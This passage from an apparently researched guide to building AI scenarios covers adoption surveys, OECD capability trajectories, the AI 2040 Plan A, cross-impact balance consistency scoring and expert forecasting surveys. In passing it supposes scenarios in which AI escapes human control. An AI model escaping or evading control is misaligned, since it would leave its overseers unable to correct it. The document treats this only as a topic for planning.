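Firms can also use AI without gaining much from it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme. Of these firms, 86 percent used AI, but only 18 percent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that service firms were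 ahead of firms that sell products. Firms that have been through a bank's programme are hardly typical, but the survey shows how much more common use can be than full integration. A scenario that gives one figure for "adoption" should say whether it counts all firms that have used AI or only those that have rebuilt their business around it.

The differences between countries are larger still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

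### Trajectories as profiles

A single number for capability hides most of this variation, so *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) scores each trajectory on nine abilities, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is roughly human level. This OECD working paper is the source of the four trajectories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The scores for a stall are the same as the OECD's scores for AI in late 2024. The last column is "Digital-Only AI", a variation on "Progress Continues".

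| Ability in 2030 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Digital-Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
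| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Hobbs and colleagues assumed in their four main trajectories that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, so robots lag in all four. They dropped this assumption to write two variations on each trajectory. In "Simple Robots", for instance, progress slows but robots do better than expected. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory does not keep up, which also holds back problem solving and social skills. "Digital-Only AI" is a hybrid of two neighbouring trajectories, with the thinking abilities of "Continues" and the vision and physical abilities of "Slows".

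Most of these variations are small. The six in the first three trajectories each change one to three scores, by no more than one level. None of them combines AI that reasons better than any expert with robots no more capable than those of 2024. A builder who wants a sharper contrast can take the columns apart and recombine them, as long as there is a reason for the abilities to advance at different speeds. For physical abilities, Hobbs and colleagues point to the scarcity of data on physical tasks and the trouble systems have connecting what they learn to the real world. They do not claim that their set covers every plausible future.

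They also attach task lengths to each trajectory by extending METR's older measurements for several kinds of work to mid-2030. Under "Progress Slows", AI could by then complete scientific reasoning tasks of more than a month but simulated robot tasks of only an hour. The doubling time stays constant in "Continues", while each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before in "Slows" and 10 percent less time in "Accelerates". The last rule cannot run for long. If the first doubling takes 7 months, any number of doublings would be over within 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months of the start. The projected task lengths therefore depend heavily on the date at which the builder stops the curve.

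The paper used evidence up to October 2025 and is already dated. In its stalled trajectory, AI completes four-hour software tasks in 2030. METR's figure was already nearly seven times that by November 2026, though on a different set of tasks. Progress could still stall, but it would now do so from a higher level. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected something between "Slows" and "Continues", though all thought a wide range of trajectories plausible.

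### Fitting a global story to a sector or a country

A nested scenario describes what a global scenario would mean for one sector or country. This is useful because most organisations, and all but a few governments, cannot affect the pace of AI research. A ministry in Portugal can take the path of AI capabilities as given, as it does the world oil price, and focus on what happens at home.

In this invented example, Digital-Only AI is the global story and there are two sectors. Handling an insurance claim takes 100 hours of work in total, 80 of them digital, such as reading documents and writing letters. Building part of a house also takes 100 hours, but only 15 are digital, mostly design and ordering. AI makes digital work twenty times faster in both sectors. Claims then go 1/(0.2 + 0.04) = 4.2 times faster, while building goes 1/(0.85 + 0.0075) = 1.17 times faster.

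Those figures apply to firms that have reorganised around AI. If such firms handle only 40 percent of insurance claims in 2030, the industry needs 60 + 0.4 × 24 = 69.6 hours for work that used to take 100, and its speed-up falls to 1.4. Insurance as a whole then looks closer to the gradual pole again, although a few insurers are near the rapid one. A regulator who studied only the industry average would miss the likely result that these few fast insurers take customers from the rest.

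The pace of building also depends on planning offices. They read documents and apply rules, so much of their work is digital too. In a country whose law lets a machine approve simple applications, permission might arrive in a day. Where the law requires an official to decide every case, builders wait as long as before. The same global scenario therefore produces more houses only in the first country.

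It helps to write down the global facts that sector writers may not change, such as what AI can do by which date and roughly what it costs. Sector writers choose the rest, including how much of the sector's work AI affects, what the law allows, how many organisations have adopted it, and where workers go when AI saves their hours. If the construction group needs robots that can lay bricks on a muddy site, it should propose them as a change to the global story, because such robots would also change farming and elder care. The British health department followed part of this procedure when it reinterpreted the adoption axis of the national scenarios.

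Country scores need an additional check on language. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI reasons much worse in languages with little training text, so a score of 4 for language may be right for English but wrong for Wolof. Countries can also diverge quickly if they grow at different rates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander compares a country that grows by 150 percent a year with one that grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the faster country's size relative to the slower one's has increased by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine. Differences between sectors can even out when workers and money move, but a gap like that between two rival states might start a war.

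### Fast, then stalled

Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. On METR's figures, a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. If it doubled about every 12 months instead, it would reach that level in the middle of 2030. AI would then be equally capable in both futures, but in the first, firms would have had two and a half years with unchanged tools.

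If AI capability stalls, a college can design a course around a tool that will still exist when the students graduate, and courts can settle who is liable for the tool's mistakes. The OECD paper compares a stall to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960, but airlines carried many more people in the decades that followed. Most of the economic change from AI may therefore take place after capability stalls, and a scenario that ends at the plateau would leave it out.

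How long a stall lasts depends on its cause. Investors who lose patience can return within a year or two, a legal limit lasts until somebody repeals it, and a technical limit lasts until somebody has a good enough idea. Builders should name the cause and date it carefully. METR's researchers at Anthropic saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds several times and were not confident.

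### Slow, then sudden

The slow-step formula can produce the opposite order without a breakthrough if AI takes over a steadily growing share of the work. The table assumes that AI does its share 100 times faster and that the share rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Year | Share of the work AI does | Speed-up without substitution (σ = 0) | Speed-up with fairly easy substitution (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
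| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 70% | 3.3 | 25 |
| 4 | 80% | 4.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 90% | 9.2 | 63 |
| 6 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Without substitution, the speed-up a little more than doubles in the first three years and then grows about twentyfold in the next two, even though automation proceeds at the same pace throughout. The jump comes when the last human step is automated, because the fast steps no longer have to wait for a slower one. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly count a burst of output from rapid automation among the three main drivers of explosive growth.

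With fairly easy substitution there is no jump, and the speed-up grows by the same 58 percent each year. A builder who wants a slow start and a sudden end therefore has to assume that slow steps are hard to get around. That assumption also makes a fast start unlikely, and it has to hold throughout the scenario. The table's assumption that the last ten points take no longer than the others is also generous. If the remaining steps are the hardest to automate, or the law reserves them for people, the level shown for year 6 may take decades to reach.

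A sudden speed-up would matter most in AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automating this research would compress many years of progress into months. A hybrid scenario can combine that jump with slow change in every other sector. Hospitals and building sites would then adopt the fast-moving labs' tools at their usual speed, at least until the tools were good enough to remove the slow steps there too.

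### A deliberately slowed path

In both of these mixes the pace changes for technical or economic reasons, but governments can also change it on purpose. The most detailed example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The team describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and it belongs with Gaston Berger's scenarios of futures worth aiming at. The story starts on a path like that of *AI 2027*, which would have led to superintelligence in 2030, but American and Chinese action delays superintelligence to 2040.

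As Alexander summarises the plan, the two governments trace almost all advanced chips, move them into data centres that each side can inspect, and set a ceiling on how capable AI may be. They raise the ceiling together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the most gifted humans, and have billions of copies work on making stronger AI safe. Around 2040, once they trust the results, they give AI systems control of things such as nuclear launch, while elected leaders and officials continue to decide everyday policy.

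The length of the delay comes from limits on both sides rather than from an average. Going too fast risks building systems that nobody can control, while going too slowly risks the collapse of the agreement. Alexander cites the lapse of the American–Russian arms treaties and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country cheating with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually anyone could train dangerous AI on hardware too small to monitor. These limits leave a window of ten or twenty years.

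"Slowed" refers only to capability. Once the genius-level systems exist, they spread through the economy quickly, and output grows by double or even triple digits each year. Every American receives a payment worth $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Growth of 100 percent a year is far above the 30 percent used as the rapid pole in the earlier growth calculation. AI 2040 therefore reverses the more common hybrid, with capability held back and diffusion very fast. The pace also differs by place, since the governments confine the fastest AI-driven growth to monitored special economic zones.

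The weakest part of the plan is the decision to slow down. The team wrote the story so that America makes only good choices, while other countries pursue their own interests. The team does not expect companies to slow down on their own. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian article on the plan, reports that Kokotajlo informally polled about a hundred people, some 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies. They typically expected a company that had fully automated its research to be about three months ahead of its rivals, and to give up only a third of that lead for safety, which would not leave time for much caution. According to Semafor, accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have rejected the plan because they dismiss the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

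### Writing a shared beginning with branches

Scenarios that share an opening and then branch are easier to compare than separate ones, because the reader can see what caused the difference. AI 2027 and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios use this form. The shared part should contain only events that every ending needs, and it should stop at a dated point where the branches first differ in something observable.

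Some branching points depend on a decision, and others on facts nobody chooses, such as whether a training method keeps working. Marking which is which shows readers where they could intervene and where they can only prepare. The three mixes above fit into one small tree. In the shared beginning, the time horizon keeps doubling every few months until the end of 2027, while most firms change little. Everything after that depends on two branching points.

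| Ending | End of 2027 (nobody chooses) | 2028 (governments choose) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Gains on checkable tasks do not carry over to judgement | Nobody sees a need for a deal | AI stays about as capable, and firms slowly catch up |
| Sudden | Gains carry over, and AI can direct research | The US and China fail to agree | Research speeds up sharply, followed later by the rest of the economy |
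| Slowed | Gains carry over, and AI can direct research | The US and China agree on a ceiling | Capability rises in steps, with long pauses |

Two yes-or-no points allow four endings. The missing one, in which governments agree on a ceiling although AI has stalled, can be left out because a labour ministry would need to do almost the same things as in the stalled ending.

Preparations that take a long time have to start in the shared beginning, before anyone knows which ending is coming. For example, Alexander estimates that equipment for checking what runs in a data centre is one or two years from being ready, so governments that want the option of a deal in 2028 have to pay for it in 2026 or 2027. They will have wasted some money if AI then stalls, but otherwise they will be able to choose whether to make a deal. A scenario tree without lead times would wrongly show that choice as open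 even to governments that had not prepared.

The shared beginning also builds the same assumptions into every scenario, often without the writer noticing. All the futures in AI 2040 start from rapid progress, and Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. Assuming rapid progress is reasonable for a plan about superintelligence, but a finance ministry that used the same opening would have no scenario in which progress stalls.

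A branching point can also offer too few choices. AI 2040 sets Plan A beside four alternatives, labelled B, C, D and S (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*). A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that none of the scenarios has the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government has the legal means, that voters who dislike the companies might reward it, and that a government that believed superintelligence was near would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Writers can catch such omissions by listing, at each branching point, everyone with the power to act and the most drastic thing each could lawfully do.

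## Testing whether the combination is consistent

A scenario that mixes features from both poles may combine things that cannot happen together. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They regard their essay and AI 2027 as coherent worldviews with "very different causal understandings of how technology will impact society". In AI 2027, a lab makes the decisive progress and governments remove the obstacles it faces, whereas in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, better AI does not remove the obstacles. A writer who combines AI 2027's rapid progress in the lab with the essay's slow adoption in hospitals has to explain why AI that can outthink every researcher cannot get a hospital to change its procedures.

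Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale". In their sense of a worldview, assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another, so an error in one tends to spread to the others. If liability rules failed to slow AI in medicine, for instance, procurement rules would probably fail to slow it in government too. A future with half the obstacles left would then be less likely than one with nearly all or almost none of them.

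This argument is persuasive for obstacles that share a cause. Many firms hold back from using AI because it makes unpredictable mistakes, and one advance in reliability could remove that reason in every industry. The argument is less persuasive for laws. Even a very reliable AI cannot sign prescriptions until a legislature allows it, and legislatures change such rules one at a time.

Some people who expect rapid change also reject intermediate scenarios. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers only two futures plausible. Either AI progress slows, because of a natural limit or a deliberate stop, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. The post sees "no plausible middle ground" in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming survives. That may be right if "transformative" means superintelligent, but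 factory farms could easily survive AI that doubles economic growth.

### The joint statement

The two teams gave a partial reply on 12 November 2025 in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a two-day workshop that July at CSET, a policy research centre, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The full text, in Asterisk, lists eleven agreements. Several depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply.

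| What both teams accept | Condition | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology | Before strong AGI | The AI 2027 authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology | If it is in use within about ten years | Whether that will happen |
| AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks | By 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
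| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | By 2029 | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | None | Whether something far bigger follows soon after |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should not rely on it alone | AI on its current path | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
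| AI should not control critical systems | Current AI | The AI 2027 authors might accept it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| A secret, rapid jump in capabilities would be dangerous | If one occurs | Whether better AI research alone can cause one |

The other three agreements are about policy: companies should be more open and accept audits, governments should build the expertise to follow AI, and the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They do not depend on which worldview is right, so a shared government baseline could include them whatever pace it assumes.

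The agreements about strong AGI allow a hybrid that changes pace, with AI a normal technology until strong AGI arrives but not afterwards. If the change were sudden, Narayanan and Kapoor would regard their view as having failed. They would find that scenario unlikely, but they could not call it incoherent.

The statement gives less support to hybrids that mix features within one period. People with different causal accounts can agree about 2027 and still disagree about 2040. Some of the agreement may also be short-lived. The AI 2027 team accepted "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and has since moved towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an earlier milestone, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines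 update* (2026) made its forecasts slightly earlier again.

Partly automated research is a harder case. A reader of the statement asked whether AI would still be normal if it did 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research and people supplied the new ideas. The statement suggests that it would, because the steps people still do would slow the rest. By the slow-step formula, automating 70 percent of the work makes research at most 3.3 times faster. That could be a consistent intermediate scenario as long as the remaining 30 percent is hard to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes what may be a similar stage. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but AI does not yet design its own successors.

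### People who take parts of both

Narayanan and Kapoor accept one kind of mixture, because their economic argument does not depend on their safety argument. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this is not especially hard. A scenario with slow economic change and AI that escapes control would therefore contradict their conclusion about safety, but it could still use their economic argument consistently.

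In December 2025, the technology publisher O'Reilly judged that the most likely outcome was "something in between", with something like AGI for coding, text and video but ordinary progress in robotics and complex reasoning. *AI is Not Normal Technology* largely accepts the Princeton view of the labour market in 2035 but denies that "normal" describes what AI will do to human life. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* is an account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. The account finds no obvious reason for AI progress to slow but expects institutions to need years to adapt.

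These examples show that the mixed view is common, but it may still be inconsistent. The account of the debate also predicts that businesses and countries will clear some of the obstacles to diffusion because so much money and security are at stake. If so, rapid progress in the lab creates pressure for rapid adoption outside it. Whether the mixed view is consistent depends on how strong that pressure is and what opposes it, and a scenario can easily leave both vague.

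### Scoring how features affect one another

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009), written by the method's inventor, explains how to test a combination using numerical scores. The builder chooses features and their possible states, as in morphological analysis, then scores how much each state of one feature helps or hinders each state of the others, usually from −3 to +3. To test a combination, the builder adds up the scores its states give to each possible state of every feature. The combination is consistent if every feature is in its highest-scoring state or tied for highest.

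Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who each agree with a statement, disagree or are indifferent. Tom respects Helen's opinion, Ray tends to take the opposite view to Max, and so on. Of the 243 possible sets of opinions, only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the rest disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both cases, although neither influences the other. Nobody entered that result directly, and it would be hard to find by discussing each pair separately.

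A small AI example can use three features with two possible states each: AI has or hasn't automated AI research, diffusion is quick or slow, and governments keep tight or light control over the use of the strongest systems. The scores below are invented. A positive score pushes towards the state at the top of the column, and the opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed.

| Influence of | Towards automated research | Towards quick diffusion | Towards tight control |
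|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | – | +2 | +1 |
| No automated research | – | −2 | −2 |
| Quick diffusion | +1 | – | −2 |
| Slow diffusion | 0 | – | 0 |
| Tight control | 0 | −3 | – |
| Light control | 0 | +1 | – |

Quick diffusion scores +1 towards automation because it brings AI companies revenue for research. Automated research alarms governments, which makes tight control more likely. Quick diffusion makes tight control less likely, because millions of firms come to depend on AI and resist restrictions. Tight control's effect on diffusion is the strongest in the table, because firms cannot adopt systems they are not allowed to use.

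The hybrid with automated research, slow diffusion and tight control is consistent. The total towards automated research is 0 + 0 = 0, which is a tie, and ties are allowed. The total towards quick diffusion is 2 − 3 = −1, which favours slow diffusion. The total towards tight control is 1 + 0 = +1, which favours tight control. The same sums for all eight combinations give the following results.

| Research | Diffusion | Control | Total towards automated | Total towards quick | Total towards tight | Features that fail |
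|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Quick | Light | +1 | +3 | −1 | None |
| Automated | Quick | Tight | +1 | −1 | −1 | Diffusion, control |
| Automated | Slow | Light | 0 | +3 | +1 | Diffusion, control |
| Automated | Slow | Tight | 0 | −1 | +1 | None |
| Not automated | Quick | Light | +1 | −1 | −4 | Research, diffusion |
| Not automated | Quick | Tight | +1 | −5 | −4 | All three |
| Not automated | Slow | Light | 0 | −1 | −2 | None |
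| Not automated | Slow | Tight | 0 | −5 | −2 | Control |

Three combinations remain: the rapid pole (automated research, quick diffusion, light control), the gradual pole (research not automated, slow diffusion, light control) and the hybrid (automated research, slow diffusion, tight control). Judging the features in pairs could easily have removed the hybrid. Automated research pushes strongly towards quick diffusion, so a strict panel might have ruled out every combination of automated research with slow diffusion. Adding up the scores keeps the hybrid because its tight control outweighs that push.

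The more familiar hybrid, with automated research, slow diffusion and light control, is inconsistent. If firms react before governments, diffusion becomes quick and the result is the rapid pole. If governments react first, control becomes tight and the result is the surviving hybrid. If both react at once, diffusion becomes quick and control becomes tight. That combination is also inconsistent, and the next step leads back to the original hybrid. Weimer-Jehle calls such a loop a cyclic attractor. So under these scores, anyone who wants the surviving hybrid has to explain how governments act before firms have reorganised around AI.

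### Changing one score

The result depends on scoring the effect of slow diffusion on automated research as 0. Suppose the score is −1 instead, because developers learn what to fix only when many people use their products. The hybrid's total for automated research then falls to −1, "not automated" has the higher total, and the hybrid is no longer consistent. Only the two poles remain, as Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would suggest. If the score is +1, perhaps because companies that cannot sell much AI use their computers for research, the hybrid remains consistent but the gradual pole does not.

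Both can be consistent only when the score is zero, at least while control has no effect on research. The same score represents much of the two teams' dispute over whether AI research can automate itself without AI being widely used. A builder who wants the hybrid therefore eventually has to take a position on that question. Other scores can also rule out the hybrid. If tight control reduces diffusion by only 1 point, the total towards quick diffusion becomes +1 and slow diffusion no longer holds.

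Varying the scores shows how much each combination depends on their exact values. Suppose each score in the table is equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low, independently of the others. Each total is the sum of two scores, so its error is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The hybrid's research total stays at zero or above with probability 6/9, and its diffusion and control totals each stay on the right side with probability 8/9. The hybrid passes the test in 6/9 × 8/9 × 8/9 = 53 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for the gradual pole and 79 percent for the rapid one. These figures measure sensitivity to the scores, not the probabilities of the futures themselves.

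*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* does something similar for German energy policy with 15 features of three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. Its simulated panel gives every score a confidence rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 means a typical error of 0.2 points and a rating of 1 means 1.5 points, and the errors grow by half between 2025 and 2050. A program then redraws the scores many times based on these errors and counts how often each combination stays consistent. Confidence ratings would be useful for AI scenarios even without the program, because they show readers which numbers are close to guesses.

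### What the scores cannot settle

The result is only as good as the judgement of the people who choose the scores. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists published research, expert consultation and experienced estimation as sources for them. The paper on simulated panels notes that real panels are usually small and hand-picked, can be swayed by a dominant member, and rarely record dissent. If a panel has to agree on one number for the effect of slow diffusion on research, it may well compromise on 0 when half its members believe −1 and half believe +1. The hybrid would then survive because of a score that nobody believes. It is better to let each camp fill in its own table and then compare the combinations that survive.

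*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into its method. Ross runs the method under different sets of causal assumptions, each held fixed throughout, and separately under a sudden shock and under uncertain scores. The runs are meant to show why outcomes differ, which a single range from best to worst cannot show. In the AI example, the rapid pole stays consistent whether the influence of slow diffusion on automated research is scored −1, 0 or +1, but the consistency of the hybrid and the gradual pole depends on that score. Ross's illustration changes the size of the shocks along with the assumptions, so he warns against attributing the whole difference to the assumptions.

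Ties need attention because the usual rule accepts them. Weimer-Jehle calls a combination that holds only by a tie "marginal", and both the hybrid and the gradual pole are marginal here. A tie can mean that two real forces cancel out or that the panel had nothing to say. Nothing in the table explains why research would or would not be automated when diffusion is slow, so a builder should add a cause, such as the growth of computing power, before relying on either scenario.

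The definitions of the features matter as much as the scores. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists a ban on rapid takeoffs driven by automated research among the principles of Plan A, and in the story AI then spreads quickly through the economy. The plan's nearest match in the table is "not automated, quick, tight", the only combination that fails on all three features. This is not a fair test of the plan, because control in the table means restricting the use of AI, whereas Plan A mainly restricts its development. "Not automated" also covers both a world in which nobody can automate research and one in which governments forbid it, and only in the second do governments have a strong reason to keep control tight. Splitting control into two features would help, but it would double the number of scores from 12 to 24.

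Sometimes no combination passes the test. Suppose accidents with AI lead to strict rules, strict rules prevent accidents, years of safety lead governments to relax the rules, and lax rules bring accidents back. Each of the four combinations of accidents and rules then leads to another, so none is consistent. Yet the cycle as a whole is a believable future, and history has many like it. Ross cites the criticism that consistency tests of this kind can leave very few scenarios or none. A builder who finds no consistent combination should check whether the features form a cycle before concluding that the scores are wrong.

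The basic method also ignores time. Firms might need two years to reorganise around automated research, and governments might need as long to pass laws. During those years, the scores for the effect of automated research on quick diffusion, of light control on quick diffusion, and of automated research on tight control might all be 0. In that case "automated, slow, light" is consistent, but only because some of its states tie with their alternatives. It becomes inconsistent once the original scores apply.

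In *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, Zhao (2023) proposes making a separate table for each period. The builder finds the consistent combination in each table that the most starting points lead to, then links these combinations into a path. Zhao admits that the path may jump from an extremely good future to an extremely bad one, so people still have to adjust the choices by hand. Ross calls any version of this method "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating the paths as forecasts fit for policy.

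### Signs of inconsistency

A combination can pass the scoring test and still make a bad scenario, because the features leave out most of what happens in the story. The following problems are worth checking for in any middle scenario, scored or not.

- An ability appears in one chapter and vanishes in the next. If AI can draft and negotiate contracts better than any lawyer, firms should not still be waiting for lawyers to redraft their contracts ten years later.
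- A cause affects only the part of the story that needs it. A chip shortage that keeps hospitals from using AI should also slow the training of new models, unless the scenario explains who gets the chips.
- A company or government acts against its own interests for years without a reason. A developer might withhold its best system for six months out of caution, but ten years would need a law or a treaty.
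- The numbers do not fit together. Suppose AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, people use it a fifth of the time and each use raises productivity by 35 percent, which is 0.30 in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues' formula, which also multiplies by labour's 0.6 share of income, gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.007. A total gain of 0.7 percent cannot be causing growth of 10 percent a year.
- A word changes its meaning. "AGI" may start as a system that passes expert exams and end as one that can run a company, and the plot may depend on nobody noticing.
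- The writer presents a temporary state as the final one. Very capable AI that few firms use may be believable in 2030, but a scenario that still has it in 2045 needs something that keeps holding firms back.

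## Judging how likely a middle scenario is

A scenario can be internally consistent and still have almost no chance of happening. Many scenario teams check for consistency but don't go on to judge likelihood. Neither the Anthropic Institute's economists nor the Centre for Future Generations attached probabilities to their scenarios.

There are good reasons to leave probabilities out. As Sarma and colleagues note, AGI forecasters have few past predictions with known outcomes to check themselves against. Their estimates also depend heavily on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although a job is arguably just a set of tasks. Officials can also use a low probability as an excuse to ignore a scenario they ought to prepare for.

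But readers who get no probabilities will supply their own, and the compromise effect suggests that many will favour the middle scenario. A government that chooses policies by their average payoff also needs to know the odds, though often only roughly. In the invented example with policies A, B and C, suppose the two poles are equally likely. Policy C, with its retraining programme and staged safety rules, then has the highest average payoff if the middle world is more than 25 percent likely. Below 25 percent, policy A, with its strict controls, does better. The government only has to judge whether the likelihood is above or below 25 percent, and a team that has studied the middle world for months should be able to help with that.

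### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most relevant surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues including Arvind Narayanan, describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists read about three possible states of AI at the end of 2030.

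In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and writes decent short stories. In the moderate one, it handles almost all such jobs that take a person up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in months or less. An ability counts only if AI can do the work reliably and for no more than a professional's salary. The scenarios don't cover how many people use AI.

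The panelists estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress". They did not say which scenario they themselves expected. On average, the experts answered 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid. Each person's answers had to add up to 100, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for the probability that each would be a future expert panel's most common choice. LEAP panelists forecast the scenarios again between 9 February and 2 March 2026.

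| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 (average) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 69 economists, 2025–26 (average) | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 52 people in AI companies and AI policy, 2025–26 (average) | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| 38 superforecasters, 2025–26 (average) | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 401 members of the American public, 2025–26 (average) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 231 LEAP experts, early 2026 (median) | 24% | 50% | 20% |

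Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The last row does not add up to 100 because it gives medians.

Moderate progress comes first or nearly first in every group, but the rows are not independent evidence. Participants in the economists' study saw LEAP's preliminary averages (30, 48 and 22 percent) before they answered, which may have pulled their answers towards those figures. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, though Karger and colleagues found that correcting for this made little difference. Individuals disagreed widely, with the middle half of the economists giving moderate progress anything from 32 to 65 percent.

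On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61 percent, which is different from 61 percent of economists expecting it. The same average could come from a profession in which everyone thinks such progress is somewhat likely, or from one split between near certainty and deep doubt.

Experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. In spring 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how AI will compare by 2040 with earlier technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 53 percent of the experts who answered both times thought the most likely outcome was "technology of the century", the level of electricity, up from 38 percent in 2025. This is a change in expected impact, so it cannot be converted into new figures for the three scenarios.

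### The dispute over LEAP's question

When the institute first published the LEAP results, it reported the 23 percent as the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected to this on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Predicting that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote is different from giving her a 55 percent chance of winning, and the LEAP question asked for something like the share of the vote. The report also left out the words "best matching", which matter because the closest of three scenarios may still not be close.

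Her other complaint was that the slow scenario, the lowest option on offer, was far too ambitious for a minimum. People who expected AI to stall had to choose it, and seeing it at the bottom of the scale might have led others to think of it as a safe bet. She cited an earlier survey by the same institute to show how much a question's presentation can affect the answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events.

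One of the report's authors replied on the forum, in a personal capacity. He agreed that the report should say "best matching" and explain the question better. He defended asking what a future panel will say, because the answers can be scored in 2030 and the institute can reward accurate ones. He said adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. He also thought the panelists understood that "best matching" covered futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and said other questions in the survey captured extreme outcomes better. Some panelists had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

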